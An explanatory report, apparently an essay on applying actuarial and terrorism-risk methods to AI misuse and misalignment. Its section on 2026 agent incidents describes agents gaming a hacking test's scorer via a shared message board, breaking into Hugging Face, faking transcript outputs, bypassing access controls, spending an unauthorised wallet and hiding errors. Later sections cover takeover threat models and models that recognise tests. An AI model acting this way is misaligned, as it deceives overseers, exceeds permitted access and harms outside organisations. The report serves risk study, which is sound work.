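A defender who doesn't know which row applies can follow Brown and Cox's recommendation and choose the option whose worst case is less bad, which here is splitting the budget.

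The number of deaths is lowest in the first row, and the number of attacks is lowest in the last. Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest in the last row, because there is a 28% chance that neither plan would work and the attacker does nothing. But better information prevents only the attacks that would have failed. An attacker who can't check either plan fails 40% of the time, while one who can check both either succeeds or does nothing. A well-informed attacker therefore leaves few failures to learn from, like the patient AI in models of takeover.

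Records can also mislead when they combine attackers of different skill. In another invented example, elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. Both groups did better with B, but the combined success rate was 46% for A and only 11% for B, because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all of the B attacks. A defender who saw only the combined rates would probably think A was the weak point. If the defender strengthened A and both groups switched to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A record of AI misuse could mislead in the same way if skilled criminals took up a kind of attack that only amateurs had tried before.

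Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that the "simple toy examples" Brown and Cox gave did not show that their methods would work at a realistic scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

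They also cited evidence that experts are bad at forecasting conflict. By their account, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts were slightly less useful than random guesses. The US military's ICEWS project, which tried to forecast crises, had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. A naive model that relied mainly on conflicts continuing came close to both. But a model that only projected the past forward would miss the start of every new conflict and the end of every existing one.

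Brown and Cox's examples show that the formula can produce bad advice, but not how often. Their evidence about experts also counts against game-theoretic models, because these models rely on experts to supply the attackers' aims and beliefs. Adaptive attackers are also a problem for scenario models of AI misuse, such as the one Anterola and colleagues proposed, because criminals who adapt to new safeguards could simultaneously change the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do.

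### Treating the attacker as a decision-maker

Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley built a bioterrorism model in which the defender prepares, the attacker sees the preparations and chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Modellers can solve such a model by working backwards from the defender's best response to each attack, to the attacker's best choice given those responses, to the preparations that leave the defender best off. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, the team found that treating the attacker's choice as a random event can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

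Suppose that three possible attacks would kill 1,000, 100 and 10 people. Treating them as equally likely gives an average of 370 deaths, which is an underestimate if the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible and so will choose the first. Assuming an ideal attacker raises the average and also leaves one possible death toll instead of three. Parnell, Smith and Moxley still saw a role for probabilistic methods in estimating attackers' capabilities, the weaknesses of targets and the consequences of attacks.

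Assuming a worst-case attacker may exaggerate the risk if real attackers want something else or misjudge their chances. Game theorists often assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua consider this assumption unrealistic for terrorism. In their approach, the defender assumes that the attacker will make the best choice given the attacker's own values and beliefs, but the defender is unsure what those are. The defender draws them at random from a plausible range, works out the attacker's best choice, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which attacking is the best choice is the defender's estimate of the probability of an attack.

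One of their examples concerns whether to put undercover marshals on aeroplanes. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance that the potential hijackers belong to one class of attacker and a 20% chance that they belong to another, and assigns each class different ranges of values and beliefs.

This kind of uncertainty smooths out thresholds in the forecast. Suppose an attacker will act only if the chance of success reaches a fixed threshold, which the analyst thinks is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The forecast probability of an attack then rises steadily as the chance of success goes from 20% to 80%, even though the actual attacker would switch abruptly from holding back to attacking. The smooth curve reflects the analyst's uncertainty about one attacker, not differences among attackers.

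*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, decision trees, game theory and other methods to the same examples about screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Such comparisons show how much the choice of method affects the results, but not which method predicts attacks best.

Evidence about real attackers is harder to find. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* used al-Qaeda's past responses to security measures, jihadist message boards and seized documents to infer how the group preferred to adapt. Such evidence can improve a model's assumptions, but no published study appears to have compared a game-theoretic model's loss curve with later attacks. Woo expected improvised explosives, which fits the bombings of Madrid trains in 2004 and London's transport system in 2005. But bombs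 were already a standard terrorist weapon, so a forecaster who only counted past attacks would have expected them too.

### What different attackers would do with AI

Predictions about AI misuse depend on what the attacker wants. Extortionists need victims who can pay, and they need to stay free to spend the money. Suppose that a criminal's ransom income equals the damage done, and that each extra $1 million of damage multiplies the chance of getting away with it by 0.99. Expected income peaks at $37 million, when the damage is about $100 million. At $1 billion of damage it is only about $43,000, because police would almost certainly catch the criminal. An ideal extortionist would therefore stop at around $100 million. Extortionists with poorer victims or a friendlier government would stop at other amounts, so extortion attacks would vary in size.

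However, victims pay to avoid harm, so an extortionist can threaten much more harm than they normally cause. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen could demand money from a government without releasing it. There might be no deaths if the government paid, but millions if it refused and the threat was real. Extortion limits damage most reliably when the criminal makes money from many ordinary victims and has no reason to threaten a catastrophe.

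Wilson, Wilson and Olwell (2006), in *Statistical Methods in Counterterrorism*, contrast terrorists with states, which have more to lose because an enemy can strike their property and citizens in return. Suppose a state gains one unit from each unit of damage it does to a rival, and the rival retaliates only if the damage exceeds 10 units. If retaliation costs the state 100 units, it should either stop at 10 or do more than 110, because anything in between would leave it worse off than stopping at 10.

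A fixed punishment can therefore create a gap in the middle of the severity curve, with many small cyberattacks on one side and war on the other. If the rival instead took back two units for every unit of damage above 10, the state would have no reason to go beyond 10. Real states don't know exactly how much damage would trigger punishment or whether the rival would identify them, so some would cross the threshold by mistake.

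The attackers most like a misaligned AI are those who want to kill as many people as possible, and they are probably rare. CSBA's *Avoiding the Plague* suggests that many terrorist groups, perhaps including most of the largest and most capable, would not want to use a weapon that causes mass casualties. It still calls it prudent to plan for at least one group that acquires biological weapons to cause mass casualties and is inclined to use them.

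Suppose a group wants to kill nearly everyone and places no value on any lesser outcome. Its chance of success starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month as it learns and as AI improves. It can try only once, and each person who knows the plan has a 0.5% chance per month of exposing it. The group does best to wait as long as another month's progress adds more to its chance of success than the risk of discovery takes away.

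| People who know the plan | Chance of success at which they attack | Police stop them first | They attack and fail | They succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| 20 | 10% | 63% | 33% | 4% |

The group's aim is the same in every row, but only the lone attacker produces an all-or-nothing pattern. Large conspiracies have to hurry, so many of their attacks fail, and some failures would still kill people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, was expecting a police raid when it released impure sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

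AI could move attackers up the table by doing work that used to require accomplices. A lone attacker would have fewer people who could betray the plan and more time to prepare. But the rows assume that attackers are perfectly patient and certain to succeed eventually. Someone angry enough to want everyone dead may not wait eight years, and vaccines and other defences might make eventual success uncertain.

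### Adding the attackers together

A severity curve for misuse covers everyone who attacks, so it also depends on how much attackers differ. Suppose that the share of attackers with resources of at least R falls as R to the power −a, and that an attacker with resources R can do damage D = R^k. To do at least D, an attacker needs resources of at least D^(1/k), so the chance that damage is at least D is

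(D^(1/k))^(−a) = D^(−a/k)

Damage therefore has a tail exponent of a/k. If a is 1.5 and damage is proportional to resources (k = 1), the exponent is 1.5. If AI made damage grow as the square of resources (k = 2), the exponent would fall to 0.75 and the average loss would be infinite. The same arithmetic linked data breaches to the unequal sizes of organisations, but here the inequality is among attackers rather than victims.

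The result holds even if every attacker either does nothing or does the most damage they can. If 10% of attackers at every level of resources go ahead, there are 90% fewer attacks of every size than if all of them did, but the tail exponent is the same. If better-resourced attackers are more likely to go ahead, the exponent is smaller, and the tail is heavier but still smooth. Any ceiling on damage would make the strongest attackers' attacks bunch at that ceiling, as it does for losses in fitted curves.

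If identical attackers act independently, the total damage will usually be close to its average, but if they all succeed or fail together, it can take only two values. The same is true of copies of an AI that all make mistakes together.

Human attackers are not fully independent either, because they copy one another and sometimes work together. Woo noted that a group's structure affects the attacks it can make. A decentralised group such as Hamas could lose members and still launch many fairly small attacks. A hierarchical group was easier to disrupt, but it might carry out a military-scale raid as long as its leaders could give orders.

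AI could also make attackers more alike. In the example with a tail exponent of 1.5 for resources, suppose the poorest attacker has one unit and an AI model gives everyone another 100. About 99.9% of attackers would then have between 101 and 200 units. If damage grows as resources to the power 1.5, the strongest of them could do less than three times as much damage as the weakest. Most attacks would therefore be of similar size, with a few larger ones from attackers with more resources. If the attackers all relied on the same model, its developer might also be able to stop most of them at once, or might fail to stop any.

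### Whether misaligned AIs would also be many and varied

The aggregation argument would also apply to misalignment if misaligned AIs differed enough. Companies train many models, and users give them different instructions, tools and access to money. One misaligned system might control a company's servers while another manages a power grid. If their resources followed a power law and they acted separately, the distribution of their damage would have a heavy tail even if each one had its own success threshold.

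The number of running copies is a poor measure of this variety. Copies of one model have the same weights, and may therefore have the same aims and make the same decisions. Suppose five developers each run 2,000 copies of a misaligned model, and copies from the same developer all rebel or all comply. The 10,000 AIs then make only five separate decisions, and if each copy can do the same damage, the total damage can take only six values. Different instructions and information would make copies behave less uniformly, while shared training data could make rival companies' models behave more alike.

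Even a varied population could produce a peak at the top if one AI could take over permanently. Suppose that 1,000 new misaligned AIs appear every year, that their power has a tail exponent of 1, and that takeover requires 10,000 times as much power as the weakest has. Each AI then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being strong enough, so the chance that at least one is strong enough is about 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years. Before then, the incident record would show a heavy tail, with many AIs doing a little damage and a few doing much more. The first AI strong enough to take over would do far more damage than one slightly weaker, because nobody could stop it afterwards.

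Human misuse could also cause damage that nobody is able to reverse. A dictator who used AI to gain permanent control of the world would do so, however many weaker attackers had failed before. For both misuse and misalignment, variety among attackers produces outcomes in the middle of the severity curve. Whether the curve also has a peak at the severe end depends on whether some attacker, human or AI, can become strong enough that nobody else can limit the harm.

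## Misalignment incidents fitted as an insurer would fit losses

Clauset and Woodard could fit a curve to terrorism because they had records of thousands of attacks, with a death toll for each. An insurer pricing misalignment would likewise look for a list of past incidents and a measure of how bad each one was. Several public databases list AI incidents, but most of those incidents are not misalignment, and the usual measure of severity is a rating instead of a number of deaths or dollars.

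### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a collection of news reports that volunteers submit and editors group into incidents. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically.

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AIID includes events in which AI nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. If an agent tries to switch off its monitoring and fails, the AIID can list the attempt, but the OECD's definition excludes it. SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, falls between the two. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed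 to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds ratings to the AIID's incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a version from June 2026 with 1,498 incidents. Of these, 567 involved malicious actors and so count as misuse, and 314 came under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The second category includes misalignment, but it also includes systems that simply work badly, such as a self-driving car that fails to see a cyclist but isn't pursuing any aim of its own. The number of misalignment incidents is therefore probably far below 314.

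Insurers also need to know how many chances there were for something to go wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the number of recorded incidents depends on how often using AI causes harm, how much people use it, and how readily anyone reports the harm. The amount of use is known for self-driving cars, a rare case, because California requires companies testing them to report their mileage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 39 incidents against 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles, although some of the incidents happened outside California. Nobody publishes an equivalent of miles driven for misaligned agents.

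As with terrorist attacks, it can be unclear what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But three of the 12 described a wider problem rather than a single case, and a language model estimated that the 2025 entries together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Those three would produce a very heavy tail if an analyst treated each entry as one event, but the same harm would appear as thousands of small events if the analyst counted every conversation separately.

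### From ratings to a curve

The MIT tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues found 1,166 incidents at level 1 and only ten at level 5. These counts don't show how quickly a severity curve tapers, because the ratings only put incidents in order. A 5 is worse than a 4, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad.

Abraham and colleagues' data on self-driving cars show how much this matters. They analysed 75 incidents from 2014 to early 2025, of which 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. So 42 were at least minor and three at least substantial, a fourteenfold drop. To turn that drop into a tail exponent, an actuary has to decide how much worse a substantial incident is than a minor one.

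| How much worse a substantial incident is | Tail exponent | Average loss, if the tail continues |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (the weights Abraham and colleagues chose) | 2.2 | Finite |
| 10 times | 1.15 | Finite |
| 100 times | 0.57 | Infinite |

The same 75 incidents can therefore support either a mild tail or one that no insurer could cover. The exponent would be very uncertain even if everyone agreed on the weights, because the upper group contains only three incidents.

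The ratings are also a poor guide to physical harm. They came from a field meant to record effects on national security, so the 96% of incidents in the two lowest categories do not show that self-driving cars rarely hurt anyone badly. Abraham and colleagues note that fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018 were not rated severe. The three incidents rated substantial included a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, but also allegations that Tesla had misrepresented what its driving software could do.

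Raters also have to decide how to classify an incident when the report leaves the harm unclear. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar database, and assumed the worst in such cases. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the team assumed the decision was wrong. Assuming the worst makes individual incidents look more severe, but the databases also miss harms that build up slowly, because they define an incident as a single event.

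Incident counts based on news reports can even show a trend in the wrong direction. Before Cruise suspended its driverless operations in October 2023, it filed six to eight mandatory collision reports a month in California. Afterwards it filed almost none, but the number of incidents in the AIID rose because the suspension attracted so much press coverage.

### A power law in news coverage

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built a much larger dataset by searching hundreds of millions of news articles with software. They grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents and found a power law with an exponent of about 2.53. If this is a density exponent, as is usual, the tail exponent is 1.53. This power law is not the missing severity curve, although its tail exponent is close to the 1.4 that Clauset and Woodard found for terrorism.

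But the power law describes the number of news reports about each incident. About 30% of the incidents had one report, and the most reported incident had 151. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may get more coverage than one that quietly loses a small company's data.

Even if more harmful incidents always got more coverage, the tail exponent for harm could differ from the one for coverage. Suppose coverage grows as the square root of harm, so that an incident 100 times worse gets ten times as many reports. A tail exponent of 1.53 for coverage then implies one of about 0.77 for harm, which makes the average harm infinite. An actuary would have to measure this relationship separately, which requires the missing data on harm.

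How Zhang and colleagues grouped reports also affects the tail. Their software added a report to an incident only if it matched every report already there. When they tried a looser rule, it merged more than 260,000 reports into one incident. The stricter rule avoids this but may split large stories into several incidents. The software also looked for only 150 possible matches per report in each of its two searches. The largest incident contains 151 reports, one more than this limit, so the limit may have cut off the top of the curve.

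### The agent incidents of 2026

The clearest recent examples of misalignment come from AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings.

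The agents were working separately on ExploitGym, a test in which they had to hack a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. On 8 July, an agent that had decided it couldn't solve its task legitimately set up a message board the others could reach. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the test generated the hidden strings. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some attacked Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scorer worked. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

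OpenAI then began to publish other cases of misbehaviour, and had published 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, reasoning that the owner had in effect abandoned the money. An earlier group of six cases included models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

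In November 2026, Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" reported that an OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. Forlini did not name the government website in the hospital-bed case, so the two could be the same event, and an actuary would have to check before counting both.

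The table puts these incidents on a rough scale of direct harm. It also includes a case from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), in which OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers.

| Level | Direct harm | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None outside the company | Models that hid errors; an AI grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports |
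| 1 | Small and mostly reversible | The cryptocurrency payment; the wiki posts |
| 2 | Unauthorised access to another organisation's data, with minor effects | The hospital-bed data; the Medicare portal |
| 3 | A serious break-in at another organisation | Hugging Face |
| 4 | Many deaths, or losses in the billions of dollars | None |
| 5 | Takeover or human extinction | None |

These levels measure damage, not how alarming the behaviour was. OpenAI marked the hospital-bed case as "critical", probably more because of the model's persistence in getting past the controls than because of the data's value.

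An actuary who knew nothing about ideal agents would see an ordinary pattern in this table. The harms vary in size, but none is a catastrophe, and nothing in the data suggests a second peak.

### What zero catastrophes in 19 cases can show

If each incident independently has the same chance p of becoming a catastrophe, the chance that none of 19 incidents does is (1 − p)¹⁹. This falls to 5% when p is 14.6%, so an actuary can conclude from the 19 cases, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 15%.

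That limit rules out very little. OpenAI's 19 cases happened between January and early October, a rate of about 25 a year. If each had a 15% chance of becoming a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe within a year would be almost certain. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 incidents without a catastrophe, or about 12 years at this rate, and lowering it to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 such incidents.

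The cases also do little to settle whether such incidents can become catastrophes. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two theories, one in which they never do and one in which each has a 1% chance of doing so. Under the second theory, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 19 cases is 83%. Seeing none should therefore move this person only from 50:50 to about 55:45 in favour of the first theory.

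Even the 15% figure is too generous, because the cases are not independent. They come from one company, and most happened in May or June. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's argument that the agents had probably learned to cheat because earlier training rewarded cheating that the scoring program missed. One flaw in training can produce many incidents, so an actuary who counts each one separately counts the same evidence several times.

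| What the actuary counts as independent | Number | 95% upper limit on the chance of catastrophe for each |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | 0.4% |
| Each of OpenAI's 19 published cases | 19 | 15% |
| Four underlying causes, if the 19 cases had only four | 4 | 53% |
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | 95% |

The 700 agents exchanged advice on a message board, and most of them ran on the same model, so the bottom row is more realistic for them than the top row.

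The published cases are not a representative sample either. OpenAI admitted it had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident, which came out after outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies.

Counting unpublished incidents would lower the estimated chance of catastrophe per incident, because a company could hardly keep a catastrophe quiet. If there had really been 1,000 independent incidents and no catastrophe, the upper limit on that chance would be 0.3% instead of 15%. But more incidents would also mean more chances for a catastrophe each year. The two effects cancel out, so the upper limit on the yearly rate is about three divided by the number of years without a catastrophe, however many small incidents there were. If agents like these had been in use for two years, the limit would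 be 1.5 catastrophes a year.

### Incidents that never reach the record

Terrorism databases leave out failed plots, but terrorists usually want people to notice their successes. A misaligned AI might want to hide its successes. Suppose that 100 weak agents each do one unit of harm and developers catch 90 of them, while 100 strong agents each do ten units of harm and developers catch only ten of them. The average harm in the recorded cases would be 1.9 units, although the true average would be 5.5.

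The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide what they were doing. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs made this way. All the examples the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. The agents also tried to edit their transcripts afterwards, but the investigators did not see them succeed. Greenblatt says the agents seemed to want to deceive the scorer, and only rarely people. This is mildly reassuring, although investigators can't describe the motives of agents whose deception worked.

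Some incidents are missing only because nobody has found them yet. OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it disclosed in October only two or three months after they happened. Insurers often face such delays, and they use the time past claims took to arrive to estimate how many recent losses are still unreported. This method works for incidents that someone will eventually notice, but not for those that an agent has permanently hidden.

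An AI takeover might leave nobody to record it. If 100 civilisations each had a 50% chance of being wiped out by AI and another 100 had no such risk, about 150 would survive, all with no takeovers on record. Two-thirds of the survivors would never have been at risk, compared with half of the original 200. For a survivor who didn't know which group their civilisation belonged to, survival would therefore be some evidence of safety, but much less than a spotless record might suggest. People might also survive a takeover but lose power, and the AI could then decide what the records contained.

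Developers also try to fix the behaviour they catch. After these incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. The recorded failures therefore happened under conditions that no longer exist, as if a fire insurer's data came from buildings that the owners had since rebuilt.

Models also change too quickly for a long record to build up. The cryptocurrency payment in June involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and by October GPT-6 Astra had replaced it as OpenAI's leading model. By the time an actuary had collected 299 incidents, most would have come from systems no longer in use.

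### The actuary's reply

An actuary could accept all of this and still object that a second peak needs its own evidence. Hidden incidents may explain why the record shows no second peak, but the record would also show none if no such peak existed. If someone treats visible misbehaviour as a sign of danger and good behaviour as a sign of concealment, no record could be evidence against their theory. The same reasoning would let an insurer add a secret class of disasters to any risk.

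This is a good objection to claims that the incident record supports a second peak. It is a weaker reason to leave the peak out of the calculation, because doing so gives it a probability of zero, which the record doesn't support either. This choice can affect the estimate more than all the recorded data. Suppose the average recorded incident costs $1 million. If each incident also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected cost per incident would rise by $100 million. That probability is less than a thousandth of the upper limit from the 19 cases.

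The incident record can provide some evidence about concealment. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Two teams could search for incidents at the same company in a similar way. If each found 20 and 16 were the same, the estimated total would be 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, and they would have missed about one. If only four were the same, the estimated total would be 100, and they would have missed about 64. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every incident is equally easy to find. An agent that could hide from both teams would break the second assumption, but a high estimate of missed incidents would still show that ordinary monitoring was not working.

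If Barak is right that increasingly severe accidents would come first, an actuary would eventually have data on larger harms. Until then, evidence for or against a second peak has to come from something other than losses, such as tests of how models behave.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

Developers can rerun the same situation as often as they like, which terrorism researchers cannot do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used repeated runs to predict behaviour that did not appear in tests. A typical safety test might put 1,000 questions to a model and find no bad answers. But the model may still have a small chance of answering some of those questions badly, and it will face far more questions after release.

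Jones and colleagues therefore measured each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. They could often calculate this directly from the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. They then predicted the highest elicitation probability that would turn up among a much larger number of questions. If pₙ is the probability that only one question in n reaches, they assumed that

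−ln(pₙ) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants that they estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that the most dangerous question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 0.1%. The left-hand side of the equation falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and it should fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

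| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that insurers use for floods and other rare losses. Its advantage here is that every question gives a measure of how close the model came to misbehaving, which an actuary with 19 incidents and no catastrophes doesn't have.

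The first experiments looked at misuse, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct figure 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts from a log-normal curve fitted to all the test questions. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

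To study misalignment, they then wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set a model's role, for jobs in areas such as medicine and sales. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. When no prompt in the test had pushed the probability of a misaligned choice above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

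The difference was much larger when they predicted how many prompts would make the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned option. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of nearly 13,000. Jones and colleagues could generate the larger sample and check which forecasts were better, whereas Clauset and Woodard could not tell which of their curves was best for attacks the size of 9/11.

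The largest sample in their experiments was no more than 1,000 times the size of the test. They note that companies' models answer billions of questions a day, so a forecast from 1,000 test questions would have to extrapolate to about a million times as many. They think their method would work at that scale but have not tested it there. The questions were also artificial, and whether a model picks the power-seeking option in a quiz may not match whether it seeks power when it has the chance.

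The method also forecasts only how often a behaviour will occur, not how much harm it will do. If 1 in 100,000 prompts leads a model to resist shutdown, the result could be a failed request or a stolen copy of the model. To draw a severity curve, an actuary would still need to know what happens after the behaviour occurs.

The forecasts' most important assumption is that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new ways. Sheahan (2026) also writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. A misaligned model that could recognise tests would be a more serious problem, because it could give safe answers throughout the test and keep every elicitation probability close to zero. The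 fitted curve would then predict almost no misbehaviour at any scale. Adding more test questions would not correct the forecast if the model could recognise those too.

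## One method applied to both kinds of risk

Another way to test whether the methods produce the contrast is to use one method for both risks. Scenario models, insurance pricing and expert forecasts can all, in principle, cover either risk.

### A scenario model of cybercrime

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has a six-step procedure for building scenario models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in general terms, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

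The team first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. They favoured attacks that had often happened before and that they expected AI to make easier. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

They then split each attack into steps, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK that sorts attackers' methods into 14 groups, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines on a network. An attack succeeds only if every step does. The expected yearly loss is

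attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, an attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, and each successful attack costs the victim $200,000. Then 10% of attempts succeed, and the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises each step's success rate by ten percentage points, 18% of attempts succeed and the expected loss rises to $180 million a year.

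The third step is to set a baseline without AI. The team took it from government and police reports, security companies' data and case studies, and had an expert review each scenario. To measure AI capability, they then used two sets of 40 hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty.

In the fifth step, the team asked experts to estimate what each number in the formula would become if attackers had an AI that could complete a given task but nothing harder. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave 50 estimates, discussed them with the others, and revised them. This took so much time that the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts for the other eight scenarios.

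Finally, a simulation repeatedly picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the expected yearly loss is.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. They fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' estimates allowed for the possibility that AI might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages by cutting off high values. In the one scenario that both simulated and human experts estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The team advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

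The human experts' results had a long upper tail, which grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable. This tail represents uncertainty about average yearly losses, not variation in the size of individual attacks. Multiplying several uncertain factors also tends to produce a smooth, lopsided curve whatever the subject. The team expects damage per attack to have a fat tail and recommends a separate model for it. Their own simulation sets a maximum for every quantity.

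Each attempt in this model either succeeds or does no damage. In the example above, an attempt has a 10% chance of doing $200,000 worth of damage. The total is predictable only because there are 5,000 attempts. If they were independent, it would usually fall within 10% of $100 million. Murray and colleagues intend their procedure to cover loss of control as well, though they have tested it only on cyberattacks. If they modelled one takeover attempt with one possible level of harm, the same formula would give two possible outcomes, that harm or none. The difference from the example above would come from the number of attempts and the harm assigned to success, not from the method.

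### How other misuse models combine data and judgement

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley propose using Bayesian networks to decide when AI makes cyber risk intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a probability for every state it could be in. In their phishing example, the variables include how convincing the messages are and how often defenders detect them. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

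Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks 10% of phishing attempts will succeed, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 attempts, two of them successful. If 20 of the next 80 real attempts succeed, the combined estimate is 22 out of 100, or 22%. The expert's opinion matters less as data accumulate. An estimate of the chance of takeover could go into the same network, but analysts would have no completed takeovers to correct it with.

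The network could output a probability for each of four levels of risk: low, medium, high and intolerable. These levels are designed as grades, so they give little information about the shape of the underlying severity curve. Jackson and colleagues argue that such a network does not need a history of catastrophes, but they acknowledge that it is hard to validate without objective data on intolerable risks.

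*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) comes closer to estimating a severity curve. The report, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers worms that spread between computers and destroy or lock up data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017 caused billions of dollars of damage, about $1 billion from WannaCry and $10 billion from NotPetya.

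Halstead and Righetti ask what would have happened if the attacks had gone slightly differently, rather than fitting a curve to these losses. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worms like these could have caused around $100 billion of damage without such limits.

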